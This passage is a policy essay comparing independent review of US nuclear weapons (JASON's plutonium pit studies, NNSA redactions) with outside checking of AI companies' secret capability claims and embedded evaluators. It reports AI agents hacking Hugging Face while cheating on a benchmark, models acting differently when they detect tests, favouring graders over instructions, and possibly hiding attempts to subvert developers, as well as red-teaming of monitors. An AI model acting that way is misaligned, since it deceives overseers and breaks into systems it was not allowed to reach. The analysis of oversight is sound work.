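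Combining the two uncertainties as independent errors instead gives lifetimes of about 181 and 49 years. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with small margins, different ways of handling errors would give different answers. They considered managing margins a bigger problem than the ageing of plutonium.

The NNSA readily publicised the result. The Los Alamos Study Group's list, *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents*, dates the JASON report to 28 November 2006 and an NNSA press release about the findings to the next day.

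### 2019: a short letter

The next review was much more limited. Congress had asked for a full assessment of the NNSA's efforts to understand plutonium ageing, but the agency, JASON and committee staff agreed that this was too much for one summer. They settled on a letter updating the 2006 study, with a longer study to follow if necessary. NNSA (2020) explained the change when it sent the letter to Congress. JASON's detailed findings went into a secret appendix.

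In the public part, JASON wrote that experiments had now found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. The laboratories' assessments did not point to any approaching problem in the stockpile, but the computer codes might not be valid for old pits. JASON complained that research on ageing had not had enough priority over the previous decade. It had received only a brief presentation on the laboratories' research plans and said it would need more information to judge them in detail.

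JASON then urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". Its main reason was that building a factory and training its staff would take years, so even if all went well, the stockpile would eventually include some 80-year-old pits.

The trade press took this as a clear endorsement. Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* reported that JASON backed a plan to begin building immediately. JASON did back an early start, but in the public text it did not say how many pits the country needed or where to make them. The year before the letter, the NNSA had settled on a plan to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency later used the letter to help justify its plans.

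JASON's brief was to say whether anything could increase the margins "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". This wording presupposed a factory. JASON was free to disagree, and it gave its own reasons for wanting production, but it was not asked to compare building a factory soon with waiting for better research.

### 2026: "aging slowly"

Congress responded to the complaint about research by requiring ten years of experiments and modelling, which began in 2021. A letter to the Energy Secretary released by Senator Warren's office (2025) put the cost at $1 billion. Meanwhile, Congress asked JASON for another study, which JASON completed on 25 March 2026.

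In the two public pages, JASON found that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". Tests before 2010 had shown no decline in the properties that matter for a weapon. Some effects of ageing had appeared since then, but they did "not call into question present weapons performance". JASON gave no numbers, but cited evidence from direct comparisons of new and old plutonium, better instruments for examining the metal, and simulations adjusted to fit the new measurements.

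It also did not give a minimum lifetime. In 2006 the public learned that most primaries would last more than 100 years. In 2026 the public learned that primaries work now, that change is gradual, and that updated assessments for each type of weapon should arrive by fiscal year 2030. These statements are compatible, but readers can learn much less about 2080 from the later one, because it is about the present.

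The laboratories may also have to make the 2030 assessments without some of the best evidence. JASON wanted them to compress real plutonium with explosives underground, stopping short of a nuclear explosion, and X-ray it with a powerful machine called Scorpius. Warren's letter reported that Scorpius had been delayed four years, to 2033. JASON asked the NNSA to do these experiments before 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

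JASON also warned that some statistical evaluations were "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially those that used historical data from tests designed for other purposes. It wanted them fully documented and subjected to "rigorous external peer review" before anyone based important national security decisions on them.

Past nuclear tests show why this could be a problem. Few of the weapons tested were old, and they differed in many ways besides age. Suppose five tests with older pits gave slightly less yield than expected. If four of the five used one design, and that design always fell a little short, an analyst could mistake a feature of the design for an effect of age. The analyst could try to correct for the design, the year and the instruments, but with so few tests the answer might depend on the choice of corrections. The error could make old pits look worse or better than they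 are.

JASON did not publicly identify the analyses it had in mind, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported new pits or long lifetimes. It is also unclear who could do the external review, though outside statisticians could check much of the reasoning with help understanding the old tests.

### The blacked-out summary

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the new pits, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another critic of the NNSA, had both requested JASON's summary under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2026 the NNSA supplied the summary with its entire text blacked out, leaving only the date, the page numbers and the title, which included the word "Unclassified".

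The only explanation on the blacked-out pages was "(b)(5)", the code for an exemption that protects advice and deliberation inside the government. The Department of Agriculture had made the same sort of claim about its crop report. Officials use a different exemption for classified information. The cover also restricted distribution to the NNSA and its contractors because of "Critical Technology".

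The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) made the blacked-out pages public on 15 July. Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the organisation, said the decision to redact them raised the question of whether the NNSA was suppressing analysis that ran counter to its programme. He argued that the agency would presumably want people to read the study if the findings supported it.

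The NNSA released the text on 7 August. It still withholds the full report, and SRS Watch, a group that monitors the Savannah River Site, has called for a version with only the sensitive parts removed.

Spaulding's suspicion was reasonable, but the text was less awkward for the NNSA than the blacked-out pages had made it seem, because JASON again recommended having the capability to make pits. The released pages contain no figures about any weapon, so it is hard to see what technology the agency was protecting. It may have withheld the summary out of caution or habit, but doing so gave people a reason to doubt whatever it said about the rest of the report.

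### How each side uses the summary

Critics of new pits quote the findings about ageing. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) calls the slow ageing the "key" finding. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the study casts doubt on the NNSA's claim that it urgently needs to replace ageing pits. Spaulding said the new pits were really for new warheads.

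Spaulding and Asplund (2026), *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists under a summary describing ageing as a problem that "elite scientists say doesn't exist". That went further than JASON, which reported effects of ageing, asked for years of further research, and judged only that the effects did not threaten performance at present. The article itself is more careful, acknowledging that JASON still wants pit production and pointing out that it had dropped the urgency of 2019. It also argues, correctly as far as the public text goes, that nothing in the study supports a requirement for 80 pits a year, let alone 205.

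Supporters of production can quote JASON's recommendation to establish capabilities that "may be needed to provide options" if ageing causes trouble later. The NNSA had made much the same case to Congress in 2020, citing continuing uncertainty about older pits and describing new production as one of several ways to reduce the risk. On this view, slow ageing is no reason to cancel a factory, because the factory is insurance against later problems.

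Suppose the country had 3,200 pits, now between 37 and 48 years old, and began replacing them in 2035 at 80 a year, oldest first. It would finish in 2075, when the last of the old pits would be 86. If pits last more than 100 years, a smaller or later factory might be enough. If some last only 70 years, many would expire before they were replaced. A reader can't tell from the summary which of these is closer to the truth.

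The recommendation also doesn't specify how much pit production capacity the country needs as insurance. One modest production line could provide the capability to make pits, and Los Alamos made 31 between 2007 and 2011. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an NNSA official set Los Alamos a target of 60 pits a year by the end of 2028, with the ability to reach 100. The government may have good military reasons for these numbers, but the two pages JASON wrote don't justify them.

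### The life-extension report of 2009

After Congress stopped paying for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, NNSA officials still argued that old warheads would become less trustworthy as small changes accumulated with each refurbishment. In 2008 the House Armed Services Committee asked JASON for a review.

JASON finished in September 2009 and found "no evidence" that these changes had increased the risk to certification. It thought the laboratories could extend the warheads' lives for decades with methods like those they already used. The NNSA published the summary that November and endorsed the recommendations. But it added that some findings gave "a different perspective" when read without the full classified report, according to Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades* (2009).

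The NNSA did not say which findings it meant, so a reader without a clearance could not tell whether this reply was a fair warning about missing context or an attempt to soften an unwelcome conclusion.

Even the public text was more complicated than the headlines. Lewis (2009), in *JASON LEP Study*, quoted it at length and wrote that it should "drive a stake through the heart" of the replacement warhead. In one passage he quoted, JASON disclosed that the military had changed its requirements for some warheads so that they could stay certified. JASON attributed the changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had originally performed, and said refurbishment could restore all but one of the major original requirements. That explanation is reasonable, but continued certification is less reassuring when the requirements have been changed.

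The rest of the summary gave the NNSA some support, so both sides had sentences to quote, as they would in 2026. JASON wrote that adding certain safety and security features to missile warheads might require a new design. It also warned that monitoring of old weapons was becoming inadequate, and that poor conditions at the laboratories threatened the expertise that every option depended on.

### How far JASON is independent

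JASON's independence is strongest in the choice of its members, which it has fought to control. FAS argued in 2020 that no administration could skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies, as had happened on other panels. This protection is real, but an official who dislikes the group can still cancel its contract, and in 2019 JASON needed both the NNSA and Congress to save it.

Congress also partly protects the choice of questions. It asked for the reviews of 2009, 2019 and 2026, so the NNSA could not avoid the subject. But the NNSA helped narrow the 2019 study, and that year's brief assumed that pit production would resume.

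JASON must get its data from the people it reviews, because it has no plutonium laboratory or warheads of its own. Its members can question what the laboratories show them and ask for more, as they did in 2019, but they would struggle to discover an experiment that nobody had mentioned. They had a better chance of doing so during the two years of briefings before the 2006 report than in the single summer they had in 2019.

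Reviewers have the least control over the release of their findings. The law forbids a cabinet secretary from changing a laboratory director's annual letter before passing it on. JASON's 2026 summary evidently had no such protection, since the NNSA withheld it from the public for more than four months after JASON finished. A congressional deadline for publishing the unclassified summary would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets.

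Until then, outsiders can learn something by comparing what JASON wrote with what its sponsor wanted. In 2009 and again in 2026, JASON published findings that weakened the NNSA's case, as one would hope from advisers who are not writing to please. The 2019 call for rapid production is harder to weigh, because it suited the agency that was then funding JASON's survival. There is no evidence that the funding affected the advice, and JASON criticised the NNSA's research in the same letter. In 2026, under a Pentagon contract again, JASON still recommended a production capability but no longer called for establishing it as fast as possible.

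## 2024 to 2026: secret claims about dangerous AI capabilities

The NNSA could hold back JASON's summary for months because it controlled the document. AI companies have similar control over the tests of their own models, though usually no law requires secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An outsider often can't tell which reason applies to a redacted passage.

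### Cyber attacks

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy for sorting dangerous abilities into levels, the Preparedness Framework, places Critical above High. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

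OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded from further tests that Astra met the definition. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and it limited access to the most powerful cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might sometimes block harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

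Anyone can read the definition and the system card, a long report on the developer's tests that OpenAI (2026) was still updating at the end of September. Customers can also try the released model, but if Astra refuses to attack a network, they have tested its safeguards and learned little about the ability behind them. The public has to trust OpenAI's account of what the model can do with the right tools and access. The most direct proof would be a list of the flaws Astra had found, with working attacks on them, but publishing it would be dangerous before the owners had repaired their systems.

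Even so, outside witnesses could check much of the claim by watching tests of the model. Testers can build a simulated network, run the model in it, and see whether it takes control of the machines. Another team can then repeat the test. A simulation may be easier to break into than a real company's network, where staff watch for intruders, so success there doesn't fully prove OpenAI's claim about "many" real systems.

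Some evidence from outside the simulations comes from an accident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but the claim about Astra is easier to believe if other OpenAI models could break into a real company. OpenAI might gain from making its product sound formidable, but the Critical label also committed it to stronger safeguards before release, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate.

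### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's most important claim about biology is that its models do not yet reach CB-2, the threshold in its policy for help with new chemical or biological weapons. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with making known ones. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

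A company can treat a model as dangerous without proving that it is. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-1, it has applied some unnecessary safeguards, but an error about CB-2 may mean it released a model with too few safeguards.

It has also become harder to judge whether a model has crossed the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic called its finding that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone who learned only that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold would not know about the uncertainty or the help it could give attackers.

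Anthropic had also reworded the threshold, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and perhaps it had always applied the threshold that way. But a model could help a team of experts a great deal without replacing the best specialist in the world, so the new wording looks harder to meet. JASON had disclosed a similar complication in 2009, writing that some warheads had stayed certified partly because the military had changed its requirements.

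Outsiders can examine the published part of Anthropic's argument, as the reviewers at MCNAIR did for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also judged to be below CB-2. They pointed out that the judgement depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that they knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. A team with access to the model could rerun an automated test fairly easily, but it would have to recruit its own experts to repeat a human study. Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the results that Anthropic reports, but they have to trust the company about the detailed answers and how the experts graded them.

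Even if everything were published, the evidence on how much a model helps someone make a weapon would be indirect, because a direct test would mean asking people to make one. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as exam questions, written plans that experts grade, or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 novices did laboratory work with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on their main measure.

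That result is somewhat reassuring about those models, but a trial of this size can miss a large effect if few people succeed. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed on their own and 10 percent succeed with AI. With the volunteers divided equally, the expected result would be about four successes without AI and eight with it. A gap of four people could easily be due to chance, even though the AI had doubled the success rate.

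The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, because it tested beginners and that threshold is about replacing world-class experts. By September 2026 the models it used were more than a year old.

### Nuclear weapons

The law keeps nuclear weapons secrets from AI companies as well as from the public. Anthropic's staff would mostly not be allowed to know whether a model's answer about weapon design was correct, and a correct answer might be Restricted Data. Anthropic has acknowledged that the sensitivity of the information makes the risk from such answers hard for a private company to assess alone.

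Anthropic asked the NNSA for help. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year, trying to get dangerous information out of it. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. After a year of testing, the NNSA had a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

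Anthropic, the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories then built a classifier, a separate AI system to detect such conversations with Claude. The reviewers knew more about the danger than the developer did, which is unusual. A reader without a clearance can't see what the reviewers asked or judge Claude's answers, and has to trust the government's experts and Anthropic's description of their work.

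Anthropic reported that in early tests the classifier told worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the developers validated it on more than 300 invented prompts rather than real conversations, to protect users' privacy. The NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had classified them correctly. If the 96 percent comes from those prompts, the classifier got about a dozen wrong, but the figure doesn't show how many were missed dangers and how many were false alarms.

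False alarms matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose ten conversations in a million are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. For every million conversations, Anthropic would get about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real alarms. A test with 300 prompts is far too small to detect an error rate that low, so it is little help in estimating how many innocent users the classifier will flag.

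The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic offered this as evidence that the classifier works in practice. The test was fair, since the testers couldn't tailor their prompts to a safeguard they didn't know about. But the published account describes successes, and readers can't use it to estimate how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

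### Models that recognise a test

A warhead performs the same whether or not it is part of a test, but an AI model may detect from the wording or setting of a task that it is being tested, and then act differently. Testers will underestimate what the model can do if it performs below its ability, and overestimate how safe it is if it behaves better than usual.

There is evidence that this affects current models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. One study showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Another found that during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over users' instructions or the stated preferences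 of OpenAI's leaders.

This is a bigger problem for the claim that a model can't help make a novel weapon than for the claim that it can break into computers. A model that takes over a simulated network without cheating has shown the ability, whether or not it detected the simulation. The Hugging Face attack shows that cheating is a real possibility. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have lacked the ability, withheld it, or been badly prompted.

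Testers can look for the explanation in the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working out an answer. This text may include remarks that the prompt could be a test, but it may also omit some of what affects the model's behaviour. Apollo Research now plans to study whether testers could detect the relevant reasoning at all.

### Who checks now

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, do some of the checking. They test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Governments fund both, so they don't depend on fees from AI companies. Both have published results, including joint tests in late 2024 of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they can withhold details for security reasons.

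CAISI also leads an interagency testing group called TRAINS, which includes the Energy Department and its laboratories, so it can draw on people who may lawfully read weapons secrets. Few private evaluators could do that. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer could decline to provide a model.

Companies also invite private reviewers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing before release. For GPT-5, outside groups looked at areas including cyber attacks, deception and the model's ability to plan laboratory work.

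The private group with the most access is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it is well funded for a small non-profit. It also disclosed two security incidents that year: attackers stole a key for using public models, and later someone probed its systems. METR believed that no sensitive information had got out, but such incidents give companies a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share.

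For its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR saw some unredacted internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

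### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's later work at Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's public and private versions of the same claim. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and showed METR a private version. The claim was about AI that speeds up AI research, which could lead to dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private claims. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

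The public sentence was true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to 2. Edward Teller's letters about the X-ray laser also left a misleading impression while being literally defensible in many places. Teller made a danger to the enemy sound closer, whereas Anthropic made a risk from its own work sound further away.

METR published two reports on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also says those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

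The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason. The factor in the risk report, by contrast, covers only the speed-up due to AI.

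Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose both that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted material. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

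Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the danger worse. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, and a reader of the redacted report can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

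These reports are good evidence that an outsider with enough access can contradict a developer in public, which Roy Woodruff never managed to do with his corrections at Livermore. But the public still can't check the estimate itself, and it knows about the difference between the two versions of the risk report only because Anthropic agreed to show METR the private one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

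On 12 September 2026, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. At the end of the month, both companies signed a White House accord that called on AI developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose who reviews them. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but it does not take effect until 2028.

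NDTV's syndicated story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish when negotiating terms with evaluators. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic later became more open in them.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

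METR is on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier get less information but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is on the lowest tier, although it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If it found that Anthropic had drawn the CB-2 line in the wrong place, it would need Anthropic's approval to tell the public. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

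Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm, and pays it directly. The two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for independence include a narrower test, that the evaluator hold no equity in Anthropic.

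OpenAI took longer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the principles the company published in September, one of which was that it should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it also lets a company announce the problem and the fix together. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study the workings and behaviour of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that OpenAI connected the programme to the White House accord.

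The first assessments are about how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards would catch misbehaviour. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's monitors may have missed during its largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. These assessments do not check OpenAI's statement that Astra is at the Critical cyber level.

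Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults, with access to raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

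Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which OpenAI's own staff may be using long before the public hears of them. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such a committee can act on a problem, but the public won't know what it read. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment early in 2027.

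Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

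Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

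A rule like this protects OpenAI from having rumours published as findings. It also makes it hard for an employee to warn an assessor without the company knowing. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and an outsider can't judge who was right without seeing the messages. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, assessors may hear less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

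## Which nuclear arrangements would make a secret AI claim credible

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own assessors and negotiated the terms with them. A weapons laboratory director has less freedom, because Congress decided which laboratories some of the director's reviewers must come from and who must hear their findings. A company that hired a review team without similar outside requirements might gain little credibility. Credibility also depends on the audience, since an official with access can read a secret review and question its writers, while the public has to judge it without that access.

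### A second team with its own methods

Los Alamos and Livermore could check each other because they had different computer codes, the same test records and the same owner. The government funded both, so sharing secrets with each other did not put either out of business. Dual validation teams have a legal right to the test data, but the U.S. Code lets the head of the NNSA decide whether to create the teams.

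AI companies have tried something similar once on a small scale. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's public models and published the results in August 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned with people's intentions as its own models, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in helping with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

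OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to publish unflattering findings about each other. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, said it compared findings because no single team could think of every useful test. But both companies tested models that customers could already use, and each had released a newer one by the time they published. A rival would need the unreleased model and the withheld results to check a secret capability claim.

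Companies have an obvious reason to refuse to let a competitor's engineers examine their unreleased models, since the engineers could learn things worth a great deal of money. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals too, but their reviews went best when no contract depended on them, as in INWAP, and worst when officials were choosing a winner. AI companies are always competing for customers. The public would have reason to discount a company's alarm about a rival's product. It would also have reason to discount the company's approval, since two companies that want to avoid regulation both gain if each calls the other safe.

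Companies may still share with a third party what they would never show one another. METR's risk report from early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had to open its systems to the others.

This solution may not last. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, the companies feared that evaluators working inside one company would take its secrets to another. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but a reviewer who sees only one company can't easily notice that its tests are weaker than other companies' tests.

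A government laboratory would avoid the commercial conflict of interest. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". For the United States, a memo from the think tank IAPS, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an enlarged version of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, with a small but highly secure computing cluster, access to classified facilities, and special powers to hire experts. To put the centre in Livermore's position, Congress would also have to give it a right to the models and test records, which CAISI now gets by voluntary agreement.

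Such a centre could satisfy officials, who would no longer have to take the developer's word. The public might be less sure, because governments also hide embarrassing results. A bad result could embarrass an administration that uses the model itself or has told voters that the industry is behaving well. CNBC reported in October 2026 that President Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The NNSA's blacked-out JASON summary shows how easily a sponsor can withhold a document with no obvious secrets in it. A legal duty to publish the centre's verdict by a fixed date would help, especially if someone outside the sponsoring agency had to approve any delay. The government could still choose a vague verdict.

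### A group that must look for faults

A weapons laboratory director must have a red team, so a worried employee doesn't have to persuade management that one is needed.

AI companies have invited outsiders to do similar work. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. These small teams had one advantage over the nuclear red teams of 2007, which could not run their own experiments. But their access depended on the companies' invitations, which the companies can stop offering.

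To match the nuclear rule, a developer would have to face such a challenge before making each important safety claim and let the challengers choose what to attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors set their own criteria instead of checking tests the company has chosen.

Challengers also need time to discover what they haven't been shown. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they might have written a confident report from incomplete records.

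The nuclear record offers little help with models that behave differently when they detect a test. Even without that problem, test results may not carry over to ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research called it "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluations, said that results vary for more reasons when testers evaluate several AI systems working together rather than a single model.

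Reviewers can compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in everyday work at the company. Apollo Research is doing some of this at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims Apollo will assess, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If that reasoning is not detectable, the evidence that no model has tried is weaker, because a model might have hidden its attempt.

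Until researchers can settle this, careful reviewers can at most sign a statement that a skilled team tried for a stated time, with stated tools, and could not get the model to do the dangerous thing. An official reading that statement can ask how hard the team tried. If the company's announcement shortens it to "the model cannot do this", the public will think the reviewers established more than they did.

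### Part-time advisers

JASON's members could be blunt because universities paid their salaries and the group chose its own members. They also had clearances, so they could see the evidence.

Two proposals describe AI panels with some of this independence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends an open nomination process and an expert committee whose members have no direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that an international body led mainly by independent scientists keep producing yearly assessments of the risks of advanced AI.

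The public would probably trust such panels more than one picked by a company. But a panel that can read only published evidence cannot check a secret claim, so its members would need access like JASON's. Neither the developers nor the government granting that access should have a say in who joins. A panel would also be safer with more than one possible sponsor, as JASON found when it quarrelled with DARPA.

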